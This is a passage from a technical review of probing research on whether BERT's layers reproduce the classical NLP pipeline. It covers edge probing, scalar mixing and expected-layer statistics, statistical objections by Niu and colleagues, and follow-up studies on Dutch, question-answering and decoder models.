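| Parsing (dependencies) | How each word relates to the word it depends on | "global" modifies "brand" |
| Named entities | What kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation |
| Semantic roles | What part each phrase plays in what a verb describes | "The important thing about Disney" is what the first "is" describes |
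| Coreference | Which phrases refer to the same thing | "it" refers to "Disney" |

The stages run in this order because later ones use the results of earlier ones. A parser can find the verb phrase more easily if an earlier stage has tagged "brand" as a noun, and "it" is a more likely match for "Disney" once the system has classified Disney as an organisation rather than a person. But a mistake in an early stage carries through to the later ones.

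Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) point out in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the pioneers of machine translation deliberately carried ambiguities forward from stage to stage. The strict pipeline became popular only around 1980, and its proponents soon began to qualify it.

### Edge probing

The stages produce very different outputs, including tags, trees and links between distant words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues designed edge probing so that one type of probe could handle them all. It splits each task into separate decisions, each about one span of tokens or a pair of spans:

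$$\big(s^{(1)},\,s^{(2)}\big)\ \to\ L,\qquad s^{(1)}=[i,j)$$

The span $[i,j)$ covers tokens $i$ to $j-1$, and $L$ is the set of correct labels. Tasks about a single span leave out $s^{(2)}$. The name "edge probing" comes from treating each decision as a labelled edge in a graph over the sentence.

For coreference, the spans might be "Disney" and "it", with the label "yes". The probe receives only the activations of those two tokens. It can do better than a guess based on the two words only if BERT's attention has already carried information about their context into those activations. The dataset supplies the spans, so the probe only has to label them. Its scores are not comparable with those of a full parser, which also has to find the phrases.

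The next table lists the eight tasks that Tenney, Das and Pavlick later used, with the F1 scores that Tenney, Xia and colleagues reported for BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. One column gives the scores for a probe on BERT's word vectors, which ignore context, and the other gives the scores for a probe that could use every layer.

| Task | Possible labels | Word vectors only | All layers |
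|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 30 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 49 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | 18 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 2 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 18 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | 19 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Semantic proto-roles are properties of the participants in an event, such as whether Mary is aware of pushing in "Mary pushed John". Relation classification labels the real-world connection between two phrases, such as cause and effect in "the burst has been caused by water hammer pressure".

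These probes are nonlinear. Each probe first compresses every activation to 256 numbers, using separate weights for the two spans. It then pools the tokens within each span by learned attention and joins the two results. A small two-layer neural network uses the joined result to produce a separate probability for each label. A high score shows that a small nonlinear classifier can extract the information, which is a weaker finding than showing that a linear classifier can.

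The type of probe can also change the layer at which information seems to appear. In the earlier example, where a layer adds the product of two numbers, a linear probe can find the label only after that layer, but a nonlinear probe could find it one layer earlier. Nonlinear probes also memorise more, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick did not run a control task to measure this. Using the same type of probe at every layer reduces the problem, but word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others. Their layer-0 probe does at least show how well word identity predicts the labels without context.

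Much of what context adds comes from nearby words. In experiments by Tenney, Xia and colleagues, giving the probe on ELMo's word vectors one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to the full model, averaged over tasks. Context helped more with syntax than with meaning. ELMo's context layers added 19.0 points for core semantic roles, such as who did something to whom, which follow sentence structure closely, but only 8.8 for roles such as purpose or cause. Relations seem to be an exception, with a gain of 22.1 points, though a list of the words in the sentence captured more than 70% of that gain.

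In the same study, probes on BERT-large averaged 84.2 when they used the top layer together with the word vectors, and 87.3 when they could mix all the layers. The researchers attributed the difference to useful information in the intermediate layers, which gave a reason to examine those layers.

### Two ways to locate a task

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) had already found some evidence that a layer's depth affects what it captures. It compared language models built from recurrent, convolutional and attention layers. In all of them, the word vectors mainly captured the form of words, the lower layers captured local syntax, and the upper layers captured longer-range links such as coreference. In one recurrent model, the words of "the new international space station" had similar activations in the bottom layer, while in the top layer the activation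 for "it" was close to that for "government", the noun it referred to.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick extended the comparison to the whole pipeline, using frozen copies of BERT-large and the 12-layer BERT-base.

One of their methods gives a single probe access to every layer and lets training decide how much to draw on each. The activation of token $i$ becomes a weighted sum over layers:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad s^{(\ell)}=\frac{\exp a^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L}\exp a^{(k)}}$$

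Layer 0 holds the word vectors, $\gamma$ sets the overall scale, and the numbers $a^{(\ell)}$ are learned together with the probe. The resulting *scalar mixing weights* $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. The technique comes from the ELMo paper, *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), where learned weights beat a plain average of the layers by 0.2 F1 points on a question-answering benchmark. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number under these weights:

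$$\bar E_s=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s^{(\ell)}$$

The weights depend only on the training data, and they cannot show at which layer a probe first gets an example right. Testing each layer separately would not show it reliably either, since information about a span may be spread over several layers and higher layers may discard some of it. The other method, *cumulative scoring*, therefore trains a series of probes. Probe $P^{(0)}$ has only the word vectors, $P^{(1)}$ also has layer 1, and so on up to $P^{(L)}$, which has everything. The gain from each added layer is the difference between neighbouring scores, and the *expected layer* is the average layer number weighted by those gains:

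$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{Score}\big(P^{(\ell)}\big)-\mathrm{Score}\big(P^{(\ell-1)}\big),\qquad \bar E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Here are both statistics for an invented model with four layers above its word vectors:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
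| Cumulative F1 | 70 | 80 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Gain | – | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

$$\bar E_s=0(0.1)+1(0.1)+2(0.2)+3(0.4)+4(0.2)=2.5$$

$$\bar E_\Delta=\frac{1(10)+2(6)+3(2)+4(0)}{10+6+2+0}=\frac{28}{18}\approx1.56$$

The two numbers differ because most of the improvement comes early, while the probe with access to every layer relies most on layer 3. The expected layer excludes the 70 points available at layer 0 and the 12 points that no probe gained. It also depends only on the relative sizes of the gains, so it would still be 1.56 if every gain in the table were a tenth as large.

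The expected layer is also not a true average, because a layer's gain can be negative. Adding a layer can lower a probe's score through overfitting, as happened in the last one or two layers of BERT-large. If layer 4 lowered the toy model's score from 88 to 87, its gain would be −1 and the expected layer would fall to 24/17, or 1.41.

### The order of the tasks

Tenney, Das and Pavlick report that both statistics gave a consistent order, with part-of-speech tags earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order as BERT-large, with each task at about the same relative depth. In ELMo, the first contextual layer was the most informative for every task.

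Named entities fit the sequence less neatly. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but its results section leaves them out of the progression. Many entities could be classified by layer 1, which lowered their expected layer, but the mixing weights were weakly concentrated in the high layers. The researchers suggest the later improvements may reflect finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a place with a government.

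Syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers, while semantic tasks were more spread out. To measure concentration, the researchers calculated how far the weights were from being equal:

$$K(s)=\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,\text{uniform})=\log(L+1)-H(s)$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy of the weights. In the toy model, $K$ is 0.2 bits. It would be 0 if the weights were equal and 2.32 if one layer had all the weight. For relations and proto-roles, BERT-large's mixing weights were close to equal, and scores improved gradually across nearly all the layers. Equal weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, so a value near the middle may mean only that no layer stands out. The researchers could not tell whether BERT has difficulty representing these properties or whether meaning is inherently harder to localise.

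The two statistics also point to different parts of the network. For many tasks, the largest gains in BERT-large came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain the early gains by suggesting that a probe can guess many labels from simple statistical cues, so only the difficult examples need more layers. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the score, as they do in the toy model, perhaps because the activations there are useful for both difficult and easy examples. Either way, the experiment supports ranking the tasks much better than assigning each one to a particular layer.

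For some tasks, the ranking also depends on a minority of the examples. Probes tagged 89% of words with the correct part of speech at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. An early expected layer for part-of-speech tagging therefore describes how BERT's activations help with the other 11%.

### When a later layer revises an earlier label

An order that holds on average may not hold for every sentence. Tenney, Das and Pavlick traced the probes' predictions through the layers of BERT-base for ambiguous sentences, including one that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Here "smoked" is baseball slang for "beat decisively", so "toronto" is a team.

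The entity probes first labelled "toronto" a geopolitical entity, meaning the city. According to the conference poster by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, the semantic-role probes settled by layers 2 to 3 on labelling it as the thing that someone smoked. The entity label then changed to "organisation" over layers 3 to 7. In the classical pipeline, the entity stage would have finished before the role stage began.

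Another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", refers to the television network China Today. The probes initially labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role probes began to favour the agent label (the one doing the blacking out) only in layers 6 to 9.

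The researchers interpret the Toronto case as BERT using a higher-level decision to correct a lower-level one. The probes show only that the semantic role label settled before the entity label changed. Words such as "playoffs" and "hits" could have led BERT to treat Toronto as a team without using the semantic role. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to alter the role information in the activations and see whether the entity label still changed.

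It is also unclear how common such reversals are. An early abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* describes BERT as "occasionally" inverting the order, while the published abstract uses "often". The paper gives no count, and the researchers chose sentences where the probes had been unsure about more than one label.

### Parallel findings

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached a similar conclusion with simpler tests in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, presented at the same conference. They trained classifiers on each layer of BERT-base to predict ten properties of whole sentences, and repeated the tests on an untrained BERT.

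| Property | Type | Best layer | Accuracy there | Gain over untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 3.9 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 37.1 |
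| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 28.0 |
| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 21.9 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 21.1 |
| Whether a random word replaces a noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 15.3 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 28.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarise their results as surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The surface tasks do peak first, but every syntactic task and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. Niu and colleagues later examined this overlap statistically. Classing the tense and number tasks as semantic is also debatable, because they concern grammar as much as meaning.

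Another weakness is that the classifiers used the activation of BERT's classification token, a doubtful choice before fine-tuning. The results may partly reflect how much information each layer gathers at that token.

Training can make some information harder to extract from BERT. Probe accuracy on sentence length fell from 96.2% at layer 3 of the trained model to 69.5% at layer 12, where the untrained model scored 21.4 points higher. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the trained model stores more complex features in place of simple ones such as sentence length.

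They also probed the masked verb's activation for whether the verb should be singular or plural. With no nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, layer 1 scored 90.9 and the best layer, layer 8, scored 95.7. With two such nouns, the score rose from 23.2 at layer 1 to 58.7 at layer 8. This supports their view that long-distance grammar needs more layers, though with four such nouns the best layer scored only 48.9.

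In their remaining test, they tried to reconstruct BERT's activations by combining word vectors according to each word's position in the sentence. From layer 5 upwards, positions in a grammatical tree matched the activations more closely than left-to-right positions or positions in random trees. This is evidence that the activations reflect sentence structure, but it has little bearing on the order of the pipeline's stages.

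De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) ran a closer replication in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, applying scalar mixing to Dutch text. They tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on part-of-speech tags, dependencies, named entities and coreference. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order, so the result is unlikely to be specific to English. The multilingual model's mixing weights always peaked in earlier layers than the Dutch model's.

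De Vries and colleagues found no single layer where part-of-speech tagging was complete. Probes on individual layers improved at recognising grammatical words, such as determiners, up to about layer 6 and then levelled off. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for more layers than accuracy on nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. A single average depth for "part of speech" therefore combines several patterns.

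### The argument in steps

The experiments support the pipeline interpretation through the following argument:

1. The classical pipeline handles part-of-speech tags first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference.
2. If a probe improves at a task when it gains access to another layer, that layer makes information for the task easier to extract.
3. The centre of gravity and the expected layer show roughly how deep in the network this happens for each task.
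4. In BERT-base and BERT-large, these statistics place the tasks in approximately the pipeline's order.
5. The tasks differ in depth because of the kind of analysis they need, and not because of incidental differences between their datasets.
6. The order in which information becomes extractable is the order in which BERT works it out.

**Conclusion:** on average, BERT's layers carry out the stages of the classical pipeline in sequence.

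Without premise 6, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that information about the stages becomes extractable in the pipeline's order. The published abstract mostly keeps to this version, describing what BERT *represents* and where. The stronger version also appears in the early abstract, which describes the work as a study of "the computation performed at each layer", and on the poster, where the researchers ask whether BERT's layers make sequential decisions. A probe alone cannot answer that question, since BERT may not use what the probe extracts.

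The assumption that the kind of analysis explains the ranking is also open to challenge. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the experimental findings in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* but rejected the pipeline interpretation, because the tasks also differ in how much text a prediction requires.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick call their work exploratory and note that it covers one kind of model, so the trends may not hold elsewhere. They add that a probe's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove the pattern is absent, and that finding one doesn't show how the model uses it. They therefore recommend combining probes with tests of the model's behavior.

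## Objections to the pipeline argument

Tenney and colleagues judged the order of their tasks from charts and did not test it statistically. Niu and colleagues ran statistical tests on their published results and on those of Jawahar and colleagues. They concluded that the evidence for a pipeline in BERT was inconclusive, although one of their tests strongly supports a pipeline.

### Testing the order

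Niu and colleagues ranked the eight tasks from 1 to 8, starting with part-of-speech tags and ending with proto-roles and relations. They then calculated Pearson's correlation, $r$, between these ranks and each layer statistic for BERT-large. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if on a falling one, and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship. The $p$-value is the probability that two unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least this strong.

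The centre of gravity, which averages the layers a probe draws on, correlated only weakly with pipeline rank ($r=0.319$, $p=0.44$). The expected layer, which averages the layers where the score improves, correlated with it very strongly ($r=0.933$, $p=0.0005$). This second result favours Tenney and colleagues, since chance would produce so close a match only about once in 2,000 times.

The weak correlation for the centre of gravity, 0.319, is not strong counterevidence, because with only eight tasks it is compatible with no relationship or with a substantial one. The expected order also puts proto-roles and relations last, although neither is a stage of the classical pipeline. Their mixing weights are almost equal across layers, so their centres of gravity fall near the middle of the network whatever the order of the other tasks.

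Mixing weights can also mislead because a layer's influence on the mixture depends on the length of its vectors as well as its weight, so a layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured vector lengths for 500 tokens. In XLNet, a successor to BERT, the word vectors at layer 0 were far shorter than the activations above them, so a large weight on that layer may only compensate for their short length. BERT's vectors had similar lengths at every layer, so the distortion is much less serious for the original result.

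### Averaging layer numbers

Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer itself. Layer numbers are *ordinal*, meaning they give an order but not a distance. An average treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 11 to layer 12, but BERT may not do the same amount of processing in each.

Suppose task A gets half its improvement at layer 1 and half at layer 6, while task B gets all of its improvement at layer 4. Their expected layers are 3.5 and 4. If layer 6 did as much processing as four ordinary layers, it would belong at position 9, and task A's average would rise to 5. The order of the tasks would reverse even though no score had changed. This cannot happen if one task has completed a larger share of its improvement than the other by every layer, because its average is then earlier on any scale.

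Tenney and colleagues published the gains only as unlabelled bars, so Niu and colleagues ranked each task's bars by height. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that depends only on order, to measure how consistently the gains shrink with depth. Here $\tau$ is 1 if every layer adds less than the one before it, and −1 if every layer adds more.

| Task | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
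| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

The gains tend to shrink with depth for every task, most clearly for part-of-speech tags and least for relations. The strength of this trend has a correlation of −0.793 with pipeline rank ($p=0.02$). Later tasks therefore do depend less on the early layers, and the order is not just a result of averaging layer numbers.

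Spreading a task's gains more evenly across layers can raise its expected layer, even if the task has no later stage of its own. If the gains were equal across all 24 layers of BERT-large, the expected layer would be 12.5, although no layer would matter more than any other. A task with mostly early gains would have a much lower expected layer.

Niu and colleagues measured how evenly each task's gains are spread across layers by calculating their divergence from a uniform distribution. This divergence had a correlation of −0.869 with pipeline rank ($p=0.005$), so tasks later in the pipeline tend to have more evenly spread gains. The expected layer's correlation with pipeline rank is only slightly stronger. They argue that the gains for coreference, proto-roles and relations are so dispersed that an average layer has no clear meaning.

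### Where the largest gains occur

If the stages occupied different layers, their largest gains should come at different depths. But the largest gain comes at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers for the other two. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shallow cues in easy examples.

An experiment by Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, allows a partial check of that explanation. They divided part-of-speech tagging into easy cases, where a word has its most frequent tag, and harder cases, where it has a less frequent one. For each layer $i$, they measured the gain over the previous layer:

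$$\text{gain}_i=\mathrm{Acc}([h_i;h_{i-1}])-\mathrm{Acc}(h_{i-1})$$

The semicolon means that the probe receives both activations, so new information in a layer still counts even if the layer has discarded some of the old.

Across seven BERT models, each for a different language, the largest gain came on average at layer 2.1 for the easy tags and layer 1.3 for the harder ones. About 76% of the total gain for both came in the first three layers. The harder tags did not need deeper layers, which weakens the shortcut explanation, at least for part-of-speech tagging.

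Kunz and Kuhlmann also compared two syntactic tasks: finding the word that a given word depends on, and finding the word one step further up the grammatical tree. They report that the expected order held for this pair, but the patterns for both pairs of tasks varied among the seven models.

Accuracy on individual layers gives a different result, peaking on average at layer 3.6 for the easy tags and layer 6.1 for the harder ones. A layer can have the highest accuracy while adding little information itself, because it retains what earlier layers added. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a pipeline claim should concern where information first emerges, not how long later layers pass it on.

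### Separating syntax from semantics

To test the order that Jawahar and colleagues described, Niu and colleagues numbered the surface, syntactic and semantic levels 1, 2 and 3 and compared them with each task's best layer. They again used Kendall's $\tau$, which checks whether each pair of tasks comes in the expected order. With ties, the formula is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the expected order, $D$ the number in the reverse order and $N$ the total. $T_1$ counts pairs at the same linguistic level, and $T_2$ counts pairs with the same best layer. For all ten tasks,

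$$\tau=\frac{24-3}{\sqrt{(45-14)(45-5)}}=0.596$$

The two surface tasks account for 16 of the 24 correctly ordered pairs. But they concern sentence length and which words occur, neither of which is a stage of the classical pipeline. Without them, the correlation is much weaker:

$$\tau=\frac{8-3}{\sqrt{(28-13)(28-5)}}=0.269$$

Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, eight are in the expected order, three are reversed and four are tied. This tendency is weak, but a sample of eight tasks is too small to rule out a real one.

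Tiny differences in accuracy can also determine which layer is best. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 percentage points from layer 6 to layer 11, so the peak at layer 9 is poor evidence that BERT handles tense there. Niu and colleagues also tried giving each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. The correlation was then 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks.

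### GridLoc

The mixing weights of Tenney and colleagues are the same for every sentence, so they cannot show whether different sentences depend on different layers. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that assigns weights to tokens and layers separately for each sentence. For each layer $\ell$, a recurrent network reads the activations $H^{(\ell)}$ of all the tokens, and learned attention turns its output into token weights:

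$$a^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\text{token}}\cdot\mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big),\qquad \hat h^{(\ell)}=\sum_t a^{(\ell)}_t h^{(\ell)}_t$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and ensures that they add up to 1. The result is one vector per layer, $\hat h^{(\ell)}$. A further set of attention weights combines these vectors:

$$b^{(\ell)}=\frac{\exp\big(w_{\text{layer}}\cdot\hat h^{(\ell)}\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(w_{\text{layer}}\cdot\hat h^{(k)}\big)},\qquad \tilde h=\sum_\ell b^{(\ell)}\hat h^{(\ell)}$$

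A small neural network then predicts the label from $\tilde h$. The token weights $a$ and layer weights $b$ show which parts of BERT's activations the probe relies on.

The researchers trained GridLoc on BERT-base for the same ten tasks, using 20 random seeds and 30 passes through the training data per seed. After each pass, they recorded the layer with the most weight. The correlation between this layer and the linguistic level was 0.503 across all ten tasks, but 0.134 when only the syntactic and semantic tasks were included. GridLoc therefore reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the surface tasks are separate from the other tasks, which largely overlap.

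GridLoc produced 600 results for each task, but these are repeated measurements of the same ten tasks, and successive passes in one run are closely related. They reduce uncertainty about how the probe behaves on these tasks more than uncertainty about syntax and semantics in general.

The preferred layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.6 layers for the depth of the grammatical tree to 2.4 for tense. The standard deviation could also depend on the seed. For detecting swapped words, it was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another.

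The token weights were more stable than the layer weights. To predict tense, the probe concentrated its weight on the verb or its ending at nearly every layer. To detect swapped clauses, it concentrated its weight on the conjunction joining them. Findings about which token carries useful information may therefore be more reliable than findings about which layer does.

Tree depth was an exception, with the probe's attention moving between tokens from layer to layer. On average, prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 and nouns at layer 7.3. Niu and colleagues interpret this as different parts of speech occupying different layers, whereas the classical pipeline would identify them all in one stage. They also treat it as evidence that BERT represents parts of speech, but that inference is weaker because the probe could recognise common prepositions from the words alone.

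### Parallel bands of information

Niu and colleagues argue that the published results fit another interpretation as well as they fit a pipeline. Surface, syntactic and semantic information could all be present throughout BERT's layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. Tasks that come later in the pipeline would then have later expected layers because their gains are spread over more layers, and several tasks could still have their largest gains at layer 1.

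Other probing work gives the parallel-bands interpretation some support. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on all 9,984 numbers in BERT-base's activations, which they call neurons, from the word vectors up to layer 12. They ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, then retrained the probe on the highest-ranked ones. For part-of-speech tags, 400 neurons were enough to come within half a point of the full probe's accuracy, while a more complex syntactic task needed 1,500.

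Durrani and colleagues compared four models and found that BERT distributed linguistic information most widely. This fits parallel bands that run through the layers better than a strict separation of tasks by layer. But they also found more neurons specialised in words in the lower layers and more specialised in syntax in the higher layers, so the bands would have to change in strength with depth.

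Information can also remain available long after it first appears. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, investigated this with a linear probe that receives both a layer's activation $\phi$ and the word vector $B$. They subtracted the performance of a probe that receives only the word vector, with zeros in place of the activation:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

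Subtracting what a probe can predict from the word vectors alone measures what a layer contributes beyond the word itself. On RoBERTa, a model closely based on BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. With this correction, the part that depended on context remained available much deeper into the network, and only the part already in the word vectors faded.

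The persistence of syntactic information into later layers is compatible with both the pipeline and parallel-band interpretations. Hewitt and colleagues show that syntactic and semantic information can coexist in those layers, as parallel bands require, but a pipeline could also pass its earlier results forward without recomputing them.

### Task difficulty and context length

Tasks may have different expected layers because some are harder, not because they require different kinds of linguistic analysis. Niu and colleagues found that a task's difficulty correlated strongly with how dispersed its gains were (absolute correlation 0.879, $p=0.004$). Since dispersion also follows the pipeline order, one cannot use the eight tasks to separate the effect of linguistic level from that of difficulty.

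Context length is one possible source of difficulty. Slobodkin and colleagues defined it as the distance from the start of the earliest relevant span to the end of the last one. A pronoun may refer to a name twenty words earlier, whereas most named entities are only a few words long. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will have a later expected layer than named entities even if linguistic level has no effect.

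One study trained probes on BERT-base for every task in the original pipeline study except part-of-speech tagging, then grouped the test examples by context length. The expected layers of coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose when examples with longer contexts were included. Giving two tasks the same distribution of context lengths could change the gap between their expected layers by as much as 1.24 layers.

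An overall ranking can contradict the ranking at every length. Dependencies had an earlier expected layer than named entities in each range of context lengths. But when the researchers used only long dependencies and short entities, the entities came first. They could produce 196 rankings of the seven tasks by choosing different mixtures of lengths.

This shows that the ranking depends on the dataset, but not that it is arbitrary. Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and the 196 rankings are only about 4% of these. In the reversal above, matching the context lengths restores the classical order, with parsing before named entities. It does the same in the other example, where constituents come before semantic roles at every length. Controlling for context length can therefore strengthen the case for the pipeline order as well as weaken it.

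### Dutch, multilingual and question-answering models

De Vries and colleagues found roughly the same order in Dutch and multilingual BERT models. For part-of-speech tags and dependencies, they used two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from news articles. The mixing weights had similar shapes on both, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one collection of texts. Using two datasets does not remove the effect of context length, because both could contain similar mixtures of short and long examples.

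One reported order across layers is part-of-speech tags, then named entities, then dependencies and coreference, whereas the classical pipeline puts parsing before named entities. Studies therefore agree most clearly on the positions of part-of-speech tags and coreference, at opposite ends of the sequence, and less on the middle.

To examine a single stage of the pipeline, de Vries and colleagues trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each layer of both models, including the word vectors. All 26 probes were correct for 85% of the test words, so the researchers examined the remaining 1,720. Some words were labelled correctly in the early layers, wrongly in the middle layers and correctly again near the top. For example, some middle-layer probes labelled the Dutch word "maar" as an adverb when it was used as the conjunction "but". Probes also confused nouns with adjectives more often in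 the second half of the models than in the first.

These results count against a strict pipeline, in which the model completes a set of labels and passes them on unchanged. They could still be consistent with a looser pipeline, in which the model may discard a label after using it. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the final layers lose some grammatical information because BERT has to turn its activations back into predictions of particular words.

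The four probing tasks cover only part of what a model does with a text. In question answering, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, looked for stages in a complete task. They fine-tuned BERT on three sets of questions, then projected the token activations from each layer onto two dimensions and looked for clusters. In individual examples, they identified four phases:

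1. Tokens on similar topics form clusters.
2. Names form clusters with related mentions and attributes.
3. The question's tokens move close to the sentence that contains the evidence.
4. The answer's tokens separate from the rest.

One question was about a common punishment in the UK and Ireland. In an early layer, school words and country names formed separate clusters. In a later layer, "detention" clustered with the school words and the names of the countries that use it, and in the final layer it was separate from the other tokens.

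Probes on each layer broadly supported the phases. Named entities became extractable first, probe performance on coreference and relations peaked in later layers, and the probes identified relevant sentences best in layers near the top. Fine-tuning made little difference to the first three tasks, although one fine-tuned model lost some of this information in its last layers.

Van Aken and colleagues' results are evidence that different information becomes prominent at different depths while a model answers a question. They are much weaker evidence for the classical pipeline, because none of the probes tested syntax. The phases also overlapped, and the researchers note that BERT can run several processes at once. The clusters show that activations become more or less similar, but not why.

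When a model was fairly confident in a wrong answer, its activations went through similar phases centred on that answer. When its confidence was low, the tokens often stayed in one large cluster. The phases may therefore reflect the model selecting a candidate answer, whether or not it is correct.

### What would show that BERT computes in stages

The expected-layer correlation and the results on Dutch support the weaker form of the pipeline argument, that information for some tasks tends to become extractable in earlier layers than information for others. They do not show that BERT uses the earlier analyses to produce the later ones. BERT might extract two properties independently from the same words, with one taking more layers.

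Evidence for stages would have to come from changing the activations. A researcher could remove part-of-speech information at an early layer and measure the effect on dependencies in later layers and on BERT's own predictions. If BERT uses the tags to parse, removing them before parsing should do more damage than removing them afterwards. Removing the tags should also affect coreference more than removing coreference information affects the tags. If the properties develop in parallel, removing one should have little effect on the others, or the effects should be similar in both directions.

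The deletion method used by Elazar and colleagues could form part of such a test, but it needs careful controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with two newer methods on the hidden-word task, where BERT's accuracy is 57% before any deletion. In one comparison, removing a linguistic property with the older method reduced accuracy to 17%, but removing random directions reduced it further, to 9%. With mean projection, one of the newer methods, removing the property reduced accuracy to 45%, while removing random directions left it at 57%.

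## Where information sits in later models

Tenney and colleagues found their layer order in BERT, an encoder from 2018. Most language models since then have been decoders, which are usually much larger and learn from far more text. In probing studies of these models, linear probes generally identify words best in the early layers, recover grammatical forms such as the past tense from almost any layer, and seldom do best on the last layer. There is less evidence for a full pipeline in these models, because most research on syntax still concerns BERT and its close relatives.

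### From word identity to meaning

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Alibaba's decoder Qwen2.5-7B, for two properties of words in six languages. A word's *lexical identity* is the dictionary word it belongs to, so "walk" and "walked" have the same one. Its *inflection* is its grammatical form, which "walked" shares with "jumped". Linear probes could decode inflection throughout the models, while lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and faded with depth.

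In the 2025 version of the study, Li and Subramani trained ridge regression probes and small neural networks on every layer. The linear probes identified the dictionary word with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but the decline in later layers varied widely. In DeBERTa, a later encoder from Microsoft, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3. On Turkish text it fell from 0.95 to 0.25, while on Russian it stayed at 0.6 or above. For inflection, accuracy was 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer in most languages and slightly lower in Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes.

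The researchers also ran control tasks that gave each word a random label. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexical identity. They concluded that the models represent inflection through general rules, whereas finding the dictionary word depends on memorisation. But selectivity for lexical identity was almost bound to be low, because a dictionary form is itself nearly a fixed label for each word, which makes the real task much like the control task. The decline with depth is still informative, because it shows that words are harder for a linear probe to tell apart in later layers. Part of the contrast with inflection may reflect the number of labels, since there are thousands of dictionary words and only a few grammatical forms.

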